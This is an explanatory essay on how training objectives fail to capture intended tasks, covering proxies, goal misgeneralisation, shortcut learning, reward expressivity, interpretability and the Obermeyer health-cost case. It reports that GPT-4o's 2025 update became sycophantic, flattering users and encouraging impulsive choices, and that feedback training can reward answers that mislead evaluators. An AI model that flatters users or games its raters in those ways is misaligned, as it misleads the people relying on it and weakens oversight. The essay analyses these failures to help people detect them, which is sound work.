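# Checking that a training objective encodes the intended task, and what interpretable models add

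## The task, the training objective and the learned model

In machine learning, engineers choose a model, which is a formula with many adjustable values called parameters. A training procedure then changes those values until the model's output scores well on a measure the engineers chose. This measure stands in for the task they want done, but it often leaves out part of that task. A model can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the task. Interpretability research, which tries to make the workings of models understandable to people, offers one way to check for either problem.

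*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) discusses a résumé screener that Amazon developed. The company wanted software that would give strong job candidates high ratings. That was the intended task: what the designers want done in the world, including requirements that nobody wrote down. "Strong candidate" does not translate directly into a formula, so the engineers trained the tool on the résumés of people Amazon had already hired, and it learned to favour résumés that resembled them. Resemblance to past hires was the proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the one that matters. The finished model gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain" because it had learned the gender disparity in Amazon's earlier hiring. Engineers noticed the problem after several months. It is unclear how far the company ever used the tool.

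The training objective is the formula that training optimises, together with the data on which the engineers compute it. For a rating tool it would look something like this:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a résumé, yᵢ is its label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's rating when its parameters are θ, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the rating and label move apart. Training adjusts θ to make L small. The labels yᵢ may record the wrong thing, such as who got hired rather than who was good. Also, L is computed from only n particular résumés, so any θ that fits those résumés gets a low L, whatever features of the text its ratings depend on. A learned relation is a dependence of the output on some feature of the input, such as the lower rating for "women's".

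Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification, the design specification and the revealed specification, which is the behaviour people observe once the system is in use. This behaviour is distinct from the learned model, because two models' ratings can match on every résumé anyone has tried even if the models use different relations to produce them.

### The two gaps

An objective that misstates the task is usually called a case of goal misspecification. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a developer or user giving a model a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. In the report's example, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. This matters particularly for language models because developers often train them to score well on a reward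 model, which is itself trained on human or AI judgements. The objective can therefore reward answers that mislead the judges.

In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns the wrong general rule from its training data. The same report describes an agent (a program that acts in an environment) that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location.

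In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) state that goal misgeneralisation requires two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, that both do well on the training data but behave differently on data the model receives later. Which setting training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others) and on chance factors such as the random starting values of the parameters. Shah and colleagues use the term only for models that remain competent. An agent that gets stuck in a corner has also failed to generalise, but it usually does less damage than one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

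For classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, a closely related idea is called shortcut learning. A shortcut is a learned relation that predicts well on the training data but is not part of the intended task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on similar new images but fell to random guessing when position no longer predicted the category, because it had learned to classify by position. People would have used shape, and counting white pixels would also have worked because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data showed which of these rules the network's makers intended.

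Papers differ on how to separate misspecification from misgeneralisation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, classes an objective as underspecified when several goals fit it equally well on the training data, and treats this as a form of misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, treats under-specification as a frequent cause of misspecification, and adds that misspecification and misgeneralisation can occur in the same system. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether the training data count as part of the specification. In the coin game, the reward was correct because the agent earned it if and only if it collected the coin, but the training levels were consistent with two goals.

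### Lipton's argument for looking inside

A good score cannot show whether either gap is present, and Lipton (2016) uses this fact to argue for interpretation in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The common metrics for supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, require only the model's predictions and the correct labels, so anyone can compute them for any such model, however opaque. If people still ask for an interpretation after seeing a good score, they must want something that the score does not capture. Lipton concludes that the demand for interpretability arises where the formal objective differs from the real costs of using the model.

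Lipton also uses the example of a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and legality together, but developers typically cannot optimise ethics or legality directly. Lipton remarks in the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that if such goals were easy to write as functions, developers might simply add them to the objective and consider the problem solved.

Simplified objectives are one source of the mismatch. Another is that training rewards finding correlations, when people often want to know causes. A medical researcher with years of patient records may hope to learn what causes a disease, as smoking causes lung cancer, but the model is trained only to make few errors, and it can use any kind of association to do that. The third source is deployment shift, a difference between the training data and the conditions of use. For example, an online shop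 adds products and its customers' tastes change. In more extreme cases, the model's own output changes the conditions. One pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk because they had received more aggressive treatment, and acting on its ratings could have changed how such patients were treated.

All this explains why people want interpretations, but it doesn't show that any method provides what they want, and Lipton was sceptical that one did. Papers used the word "interpretable" for several different properties, often without defining it, which gave their claims what Lipton called "a quasi-scientific character". Some of the stated motives were also flawed. If trusting a model just means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretation adds nothing. Lipton also disputed that simple model types are inherently interpretable.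 A linear model (a weighted sum of inputs) with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. For some problems, richer loss functions and better metrics might narrow the mismatch between objective and task without any interpretation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, reach a similar view by distinguishing uncertainty from incompleteness. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and reason with it. Incompleteness means that the problem statement leaves something out, which produces a bias of unknown size. Their example is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. More cholesterol data would reduce the uncertainty in the system's estimates, but the system would still ignore adherence.

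Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for interpretability stems from incompleteness in how a problem is formalised. Some systems can therefore do without it, either because a bad result has no significant consequences or because long study and real use have validated the system well enough. Their examples include postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They claim only that explanations are one way to make the effects of a gap in the formalisation visible. Someone still has to recognise the gap from those effects.

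*Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of AI safety research priorities, separates validation (whether the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society) from verification (whether the system meets the specification), and lists interpretability under verification. The arguments of Lipton and of Doshi-Velez and Kim imply that it belongs at least as much under validation. Amazon's screener, for example, roughly met its specification, but the specification was faulty, and what the model had learned was evidence of that fault.

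### Transparency, post hoc explanation and access

Lipton sorts interpretability into two broad kinds. Transparency means understanding the mechanism by which a model works, and it can hold at different levels:

- **Simulatability:** a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one node of a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
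- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it will converge on a single solution. Linear models have this property and deep neural networks lack it.

Decomposability is the most useful kind of transparency for checking learned relations. A model is decomposable if a person can read and understand its parts directly, which lets them point to one part and state what it does. The parts still need careful interpretation. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

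A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. It may be a text from a second model, a picture of what the network has learned, a set of similar cases, or an attribution, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. A saliency map, a common attribution for images, marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the result. These methods are appealing largely because they work on opaque models without reducing accuracy, but they can mislead. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may make the saliency map look very different. A model that learns to imitate people's explanations may produce plausible ones that do not describe the decisions at all. Universities have similarly cited "leadership" or "originality" to explain admissions decisions that disguised racial or gender discrimination. Lipton also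 complained that, as of 2018, the literature had no rigorous standard for when such an explanation is correct.

An inspector's options also depend on their access to the model. With query access, also called black-box access, they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper and colleagues, argues that white-box access lets auditors interpret a model more thoroughly, run stronger attacks on it and retrain it to see what changes. The paper also argues for access to training data, code and documentation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide how much access outside parties get, and often grant only query access.

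Some useful checks require only query access. In an intervention test, the tester changes one feature of the input, or one internal part of the model, and checks whether the output changes. Anyone able to submit résumés to Amazon's screener could have deleted the word "women's" from one and compared the ratings before and after. Knowing which word to delete is harder, and reading the model may help with this in a way that testing does not.

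### What an inspection can prove

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that very high confidence in a system requires a thorough understanding of its internal design and operation in addition to testing. Inspecting a trained model provides some of that understanding, though how much it proves depends on what the inspectors find.

Suppose someone claims that the screener learned to pick strong candidates. If an inspector finds that the word "women's" lowers the rating, the claim is false, whatever the screener's test score. If the inspector finds nothing wrong, the claim may be true, but the inspector may also have read the wrong part of the model, used a method that cannot reveal such a relation, or tried only inputs that never bring it out. A clean result is stronger evidence when the method has a record of finding faults. One way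 to build that record is a planted-flaw test, in which researchers put a known defect into a model and check whether the method finds it.

The refutation holds only if the relation is really in the model, which a post hoc explanation may get wrong, and if the relation is bad. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that in medicine people may want a model that improves on human judgement, so a relation that surprises a doctor may be either a shortcut or a discovery.

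Finding that a model has learned a bad relation also doesn't identify the cause. Geirhos and colleagues trace a learned rule to the model's architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation procedure, and a fault in any of them can produce the same symptom. Architecture mattered in the star-and-moon network. A convolutional network could not have used position, because it handles a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears in the image.

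Shah and colleagues describe a failure caused by the training data. Their agent moved around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step tests after the monsters had gone, and so gathered fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes with the same reward behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. Only the episode length had changed, so the reward formula did not cause the failure. With Amazon's screener, the labels themselves were biased, and a better optimiser would probably have reproduced the bias more faithfully. Inspection alone could not have distinguished these cases; it was also necessary to change one possible cause, retrain the model and check whether the learned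 relation persisted.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpreting a model can count as evaluating it, alongside benchmark scores, only if the resulting claims meet scientific standards. Each claim must be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It must also be reproducible across runs and on inputs unlike the training data, and it must predict how the model will behave in untested conditions.

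Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and picks the masculine "el doctor". In hypothetical toy training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. An inspector finds a neuron, a single unit of the network, that causes the model to pick the masculine word. The neuron fires for doctors, which suggests bias, but it also fires for males, so it may only be registering a gender given in the sentence. The training data can't distinguish these readings, but a sentence about a man who is not a doctor could, because the neuron should fire for it only if it detects males. Until someone runs that kind of test, the neuron is only possible evidence that the model is biased.

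Lee and colleagues then grade four families of methods against their three standards, and none meets them all. Attention, which shows how heavily a language model weighs each part of its input, fails all three. Probing, in which a small classifier tries to detect a property from the model's internal activity, passes on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the other two. Concept bottleneck models, which route each prediction through concepts that experts have named, pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction. Sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into a long list of candidate concepts, fail on reproducibility. These grades are judgements in a position paper, but a concrete case supports the last one. Researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature that tracked a model's refusals, but it did not generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text.

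## Writing the task down as a training objective

To turn an intention into a training objective, an engineer has to decide what the model should predict or earn reward for, how heavily to penalize each kind of error, which requirements to treat as constraints, and which cases to average over. Each decision can leave out part of the intended task, and more training won't restore it, because training depends only on the objective and the data.

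### Four decisions in a hiring tool

Lipton's hiring example has three aims (productivity, ethics and legality), and only productivity has an obvious score. That score still requires a label, such as a supervisor's rating, sales, or years with the company. A supervisor's rating includes the supervisor's prejudices, sales depend on the person's territory, and years with the company rank a mediocre employee who stays higher than an excellent one who leaves. All three labels exist only for people the company hired, so the data contain nothing about how rejected applicants would have done.

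The engineers must also decide how much weight to give each kind of error. Suppose the model estimates a probability p that an applicant is strong. Plain accuracy counts rejecting a strong applicant and interviewing a weak one as equally bad, so the best rule is to interview anyone with p above 1/2. If rejecting a strong applicant is five times as bad as interviewing a weak one, an interview is worthwhile when 5p > 1 − p, which means p above 1/6. An applicant with p = 0.3 would then be interviewed instead of rejected.

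How an objective weights errors also matters when a model predicts a quantity. Suppose three patients with identical records later have medical costs of $1,000, $1,000 and $10,000. Training on squared error pushes the prediction towards their mean, $4,000, while training on absolute error pushes it towards their median, $1,000. A clinic that wants to find people who may become very ill should care which error measure its supplier used.

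Some ethical and legal requirements can be written as formulas and used as constraints. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a US guideline that every group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If 25% of women who apply get offers, at least 20% of men should. A screener can meet that ratio and still reject individual applicants for unlawful reasons.

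Formulas for fairness also conflict with each other. Equalised odds requires that strong applicants have the same chance of a high rating in every group, and likewise for weak applicants. Calibration requires that the same share of highly rated applicants are strong in every group. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are strong and 20 of 100 in group B, and the tool gives high ratings to 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones in both groups. This satisfies equalised odds but not calibration, because 40 of the 50 highly rated applicants in group A are strong (80%), compared with 16 of the 32 in group B (50%). *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that both conditions can hold together only in special cases, such as error-free prediction. It adds that neither condition stops a model from preserving a bias already in the labels.

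The objective averages over whichever cases the engineers collected, so a large group dominates the average. If 88% of cases come from one group, a change that lowers that group's error by 1 point and raises the error for everyone else by 5 points still lowers the average error by 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28 points.

### Health cost as a label for health need

A well-documented example of a faulty label comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The intended task was to find the patients with the greatest health needs. As a proxy for need, the tool predicted each patient's total medical spending for the following year, using a year of insurance claims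 data that included age, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. The tool looked fair when judged by spending, since Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score.

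Both results can hold because Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care, and to mistrust and discrimination within the health system. Even a model that predicted spending perfectly would underestimate Black patients' needs. To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a correction, replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

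They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table describes the patients whom each model scored at or above the 97th percentile.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
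| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, and an engineer could have defended any of the labels. But the choice of label almost doubled the share of Black patients in the high-risk group.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, but kept the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. Doctors' discretion had reduced the disparity much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

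The researchers could find this fault without examining the model's internal workings. They needed to know what the label was and to have a second measure of health that the objective didn't include, which the hospital happened to have. Their preferred label, a count of chronic conditions, is still a proxy. The programme is meant for the patients who will benefit most from it, and the count identifies them only if the sickest patients benefit most, which developers of these tools assume.

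Later work on the same case looks for ways to catch such problems earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method that compares candidate labels by how learnable they are for each racial group. Its developers report that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, were enough to pick the least biased of the three labels above, though someone still has to propose the candidates. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the choice of inputs instead. When the label is wrong, adding inputs can do harm. For example, the number of specialist visits helps to predict spending, but between two equally ill patients it may mostly reflect who can get an appointment.

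### A task that no reward can express

Obermeyer and colleagues could fix their objective by finding a better label. But for some tasks, no choice of numbers can encode the task if the description of the situation stays the same. The clearest results concern reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number called a reward after each action, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state the agent can be in. Rewards are usually Markov, meaning they depend only on the current step.

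In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks Markov rewards can express. One of their counterexamples has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The task is to act differently in the two states. If π₁₂ is the policy that takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and the other policies are named the same way, then π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable, and π₁₁ and π₂₂ are not. We assume that the agent visits both states whichever policy it follows.

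Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected total reward the agent can still get after taking action a in state s. A policy is optimal exactly when it takes an action with the largest Q* in every state it visits. The proof then has four steps:

1. If π₁₂ is optimal, a₁ has the largest Q* in s₀, and a₂ has the largest Q* in s₁.
2. If π₂₁ is optimal, a₂ has the largest Q* in s₀, and a₁ has the largest Q* in s₁.
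3. If both policies are optimal, the two actions must therefore tie in each state.
4. But then π₁₁ and π₂₂ also take only actions with the largest Q*, so they are optimal too.

No Markov reward can make the two acceptable policies optimal without making the unacceptable ones optimal as well.

A designer might make the weaker demand that both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. That also fails if, for example, the agent visits s₀ once and then s₁ once. Each policy's total is one reward from s₀ plus one from s₁, so π₁₂ and π₂₁ together earn the same four rewards as π₁₁ and π₂₂ together. The weaker demand does make some other tasks expressible. If every policy except π₂₂ is acceptable, for instance, the designer can assign a lower reward to a₂ than to a₁ in both states.

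*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward if and only if it contains exactly the policies that keep to some list of permitted actions in each state. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test because the right action in one state depends on the actions taken in others. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" fails because a list that permits all three moves also permits playing rock every time.

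These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets of policies aren't much like the tasks people want done, so the experiment gives little idea of how often a designer will meet the problem.

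The usual reply is that the state description is at fault. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a richer state resolves the two-state case. If s₁ is split into "s₁ after a₁" and "s₁ after a₂", the reward can be 1 whenever the action differs from the one recorded in the state. Each state then has its own list of permitted actions, and the unacceptable behaviour gets no reward.

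Bowling and colleagues also give a general version. If someone's preferences over histories satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice, a utility function u represents them, and the designer can pay the agent at each step the change in u that the step brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far and t is the new step. This reward generally requires a complete record of the history. Twenty steps with two actions each give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible action sequences, and an agent that treats each as a separate state has very little experience of any of them. An algorithm in *Rewarding Behaviors* constructs the extra states automatically, but its user must first write the history-dependent reward as a logical formula. Extra memory doesn't help with rock, paper and scissors, because the enlarged problem still has an optimal policy that never randomises.

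The result is useful to designers as a warning. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. According to *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, people can use such algorithms to detect that a state description is too poor for the task. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

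Limits on an average are harder to repair. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its owner wants the highest earnings that keep average energy use within a budget. Plan A earns 4 and uses exactly the budget, plan B earns 10 and goes one unit over, and plan C earns 4 and stays one unit under. The owner prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But if a coin toss chooses between B and C each day, the taxi averages earnings of 7 and meets the limit on average. Tossing between A and C also meets the limit but earns only 4, so the owner now prefers the mixture that contains B.

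We could try to reproduce this with one reward, earnings plus λ for each unit of energy saved. A beats B only if 4 > 10 − λ, so λ must be above 6. The mixture with B beats the mixture with A only if 7 > 4 + λ/2, so λ must be below 6. No other single reward works either, because mixing in C adds the same amount to both sides. Bowling and colleagues show that such a goal violates the independence axiom, one of the four they require. Someone who accepts the axiom may conclude that the goal is incoherent, but an owner with a legal limit on average energy use will probably keep the goal and use an algorithm that handles constraints separately.

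### What happens to the things a proxy omits

Most objectives leave things out because nobody could measure or list them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse when this does harm. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine optimises a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every uncounted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If an uncounted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it, spend the freed resources on a counted attribute and raise its score, so it would not have settled.

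For example, suppose a budget of 100 covers two goods, x and y. True utility is ln x + ln y, but the proxy counts only x.

| x | y | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 99.99 | about 0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | 99.9999 | −4.61 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises true utility. Past the midpoint, raising the proxy further lowers true utility, which falls without limit as y approaches zero. Almost all of this loss happens while the proxy gains its last few points, so someone watching only the proxy would see a system near its maximum score and still improving slightly.

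Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommendation site whose goals are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard to measure. In their simulation, optimizing a proxy that includes only two of the four goals, whichever two they are, eventually leaves true utility lower than it was at the start.

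Their main theorem shows that the loss is unlimited under two conditions. First, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak to show that optimisation will do harm, because a lower limit on the omitted attribute may prevent it. If y cannot go below 20 in the example above, a machine that starts at (10, 90) ends at (80, 20), which raises utility from 6.80 to 7.38. The conditions are too strong because they exclude any utility function with a worst possible value, and proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

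Neth proposes a simpler test. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one, then fully optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. With the floor at 20, a start at (50, 50) meets this condition and a start at (10, 90) does not. For each omitted attribute, a designer can ask whether the best attainable result would still be worse than today if that attribute fell as low as it can go. Both Neth's result and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's describe only the long run, not how soon the decline begins.

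Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the machine from changing the omitted attributes. The other is to keep revising the proxy so that it counts whatever currently matters most per unit of resources. At (90, 10), one more unit of y adds about 0.1 to utility and one more unit of x adds about 0.01, so the designer should switch the proxy to y. In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best attainable state. Neth objects that both remedies require people to measure the things they left out because they couldn't measure them. Neth suggests a more modest policy of optimising until things are noticeably getting worse, then stopping and writing a better proxy. This requires only that people can tell whether things are improving and can stop the optimisation.

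### Objectives learned from people's ratings

Developers of language models avoid part of the problem by learning the formula from people's judgements. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. A common version fits a score r so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Training a language model on these scores teaches it qualities that people can recognise but can't define, such as tact or clarity. It can also reward answers that mislead the raters, and it ignores later consequences.

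In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem partly to the training objective. The company already combined several reward signals in training, and for this update it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI initially judged that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

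Invented numbers show how a reasonable addition can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the objective is the main signal plus w times the clicks, the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds about 0.57. Adding clicks was sensible because they carry information about whether an answer helped, but the weight determined what the model learned to do.

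OpenAI's offline evaluations and its trial with a small group of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and it released the update. The trial was a weak check on the objective because it relied on users' immediate reactions, the same kind of evidence that the new signal rewarded. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the click signal, so its view of how much that signal contributed is a judgement. The withdrawal of the update resembles Neth's modest policy, and it worked because users could see the fault within days.

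### Written specifications and rubrics

Developers also write their intentions down in prose. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Two months later, the company released a model that violated it. A specification helps people agree on the intended task and recognise violations, but it affects training only if someone converts it into examples or scores.

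There are several ways to write a task down as a training objective. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI gave a judge model the text of the relevant safety policies and used its scores as a reward. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that mostly explains values and the reasons for them, with firm rules for only a few cases. The company reports that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. In both methods, the objective encodes a model's reading of the text rather than the text itself, including any mistakes in that reading.

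Written specifications also have gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve leading models. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of the scenarios, and the researchers traced many of these cases to principles that contradict each other or are too vague to settle the choice. If a specification lists honesty and kindness without stating how to weigh them against each other, the examples and scores used in training will determine the weighting.

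Rubrics are more concrete. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular question, and a judge model checks an answer against each of them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with such lists. In one version the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

R = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about current medicines and 2 for explaining the likely cause. An answer that does the first and last earns 7 of the 10 points, so it scores 0.7.

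A doctor can read this objective line by line and object to a weight or a missing item, which nobody can do with click data. But writing good rubrics takes a lot of expert work. For HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians helped produce 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. A rubric is also the kind of proxy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, because it scores some attributes and leaves out the rest. The answer about chest pain would still score 0.7 if it also contained an invented drug dose, unless the rubric included a criterion for that.

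Ratings work well for qualities that people recognise at once, specifications for conduct that developers can state in advance, and rubrics for questions where experts know what a good answer contains. All three can miss harms that the rater can't see or the writer didn't foresee. Developers can combine them, but then they have to choose how much weight to give each, and a poor balance between training signals was at least partly why GPT-4o's update went wrong.

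### The written list

Before training starts, the designers can record what each of their decisions leaves out and what evidence could reveal the loss. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* turns the first entry into a question for medical models: is the prediction target an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs? For the care-management tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a fuller list might look like this:

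| Decision | What the objective leaves out | Evidence that could reveal the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict next year's spending | Illness that goes untreated | Chronic conditions, blood pressure and blood sugar at each score |
| Price errors in dollars | Whether an error of $1,000 hides untreated diabetes or an optional operation | Errors broken down by type of care |
| Remove race from the inputs | Any requirement that patients with equal scores be equally ill | Health compared by race at each score |
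| Train on insurance claims | People without insurance, and care that produces no claim | Records from clinics that treat uninsured patients |
| Assume the sickest benefit most | The actual effect of the programme on each patient | A trial that varies who receives the extra care |

The hospital's existing records were enough to check the first and third rows. The last row needs a new experiment, and until someone runs it the designers should record the assumption as untested. People who know the work, such as nurses or recruiters, are likely to find omissions that engineers miss. Each entry also gives the designers something to look for in the trained model, such as heavy reliance on past spending where a doctor would expect it to rely on diagnoses.

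## Why a good test score does not show that the task was learned

Designers who have listed what an objective leaves out will usually still judge the trained model by its score on a held-out test. Engineers set aside some of the labelled examples at random, train the model on the rest, and compute its average error on the examples they set aside. If P is the process that produced the data, this average estimates

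R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

which is the error to expect from model f on new cases from the same process. With 10,000 test cases and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points either way. The test also exposes a model that has merely memorised its training examples, because memorised answers don't help with new ones.

A test score estimates accuracy only on cases from P, the distribution the test data came from. A random split puts the same regularities into the training and test data, so a shortcut that works on one also works on the other. Suppose a technician's marker in the corner of an X-ray agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of a hospital's images, while the visible signs of disease agree with it in 90%. A model that relies only on the marker scores 95% on the held-out images, higher than a model that relies on the signs of disease,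 but it does no better than guessing at a clinic that doesn't use markers.

Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, are a real example because they appear in many of the X-rays with that label. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks on 24,000 X-rays and measured their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The networks averaged 0.85 when every collapsed lung in the test had a drain and 0.77 when none did. On X-rays from another source, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. Patients with drains may differ in other ways that make their X-rays easier to classify, so the drain may not explain the whole gap. But patients without drains most need a diagnosis, since nobody has treated them yet.

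### A pooled score from two hospitals

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The network scored an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals together, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

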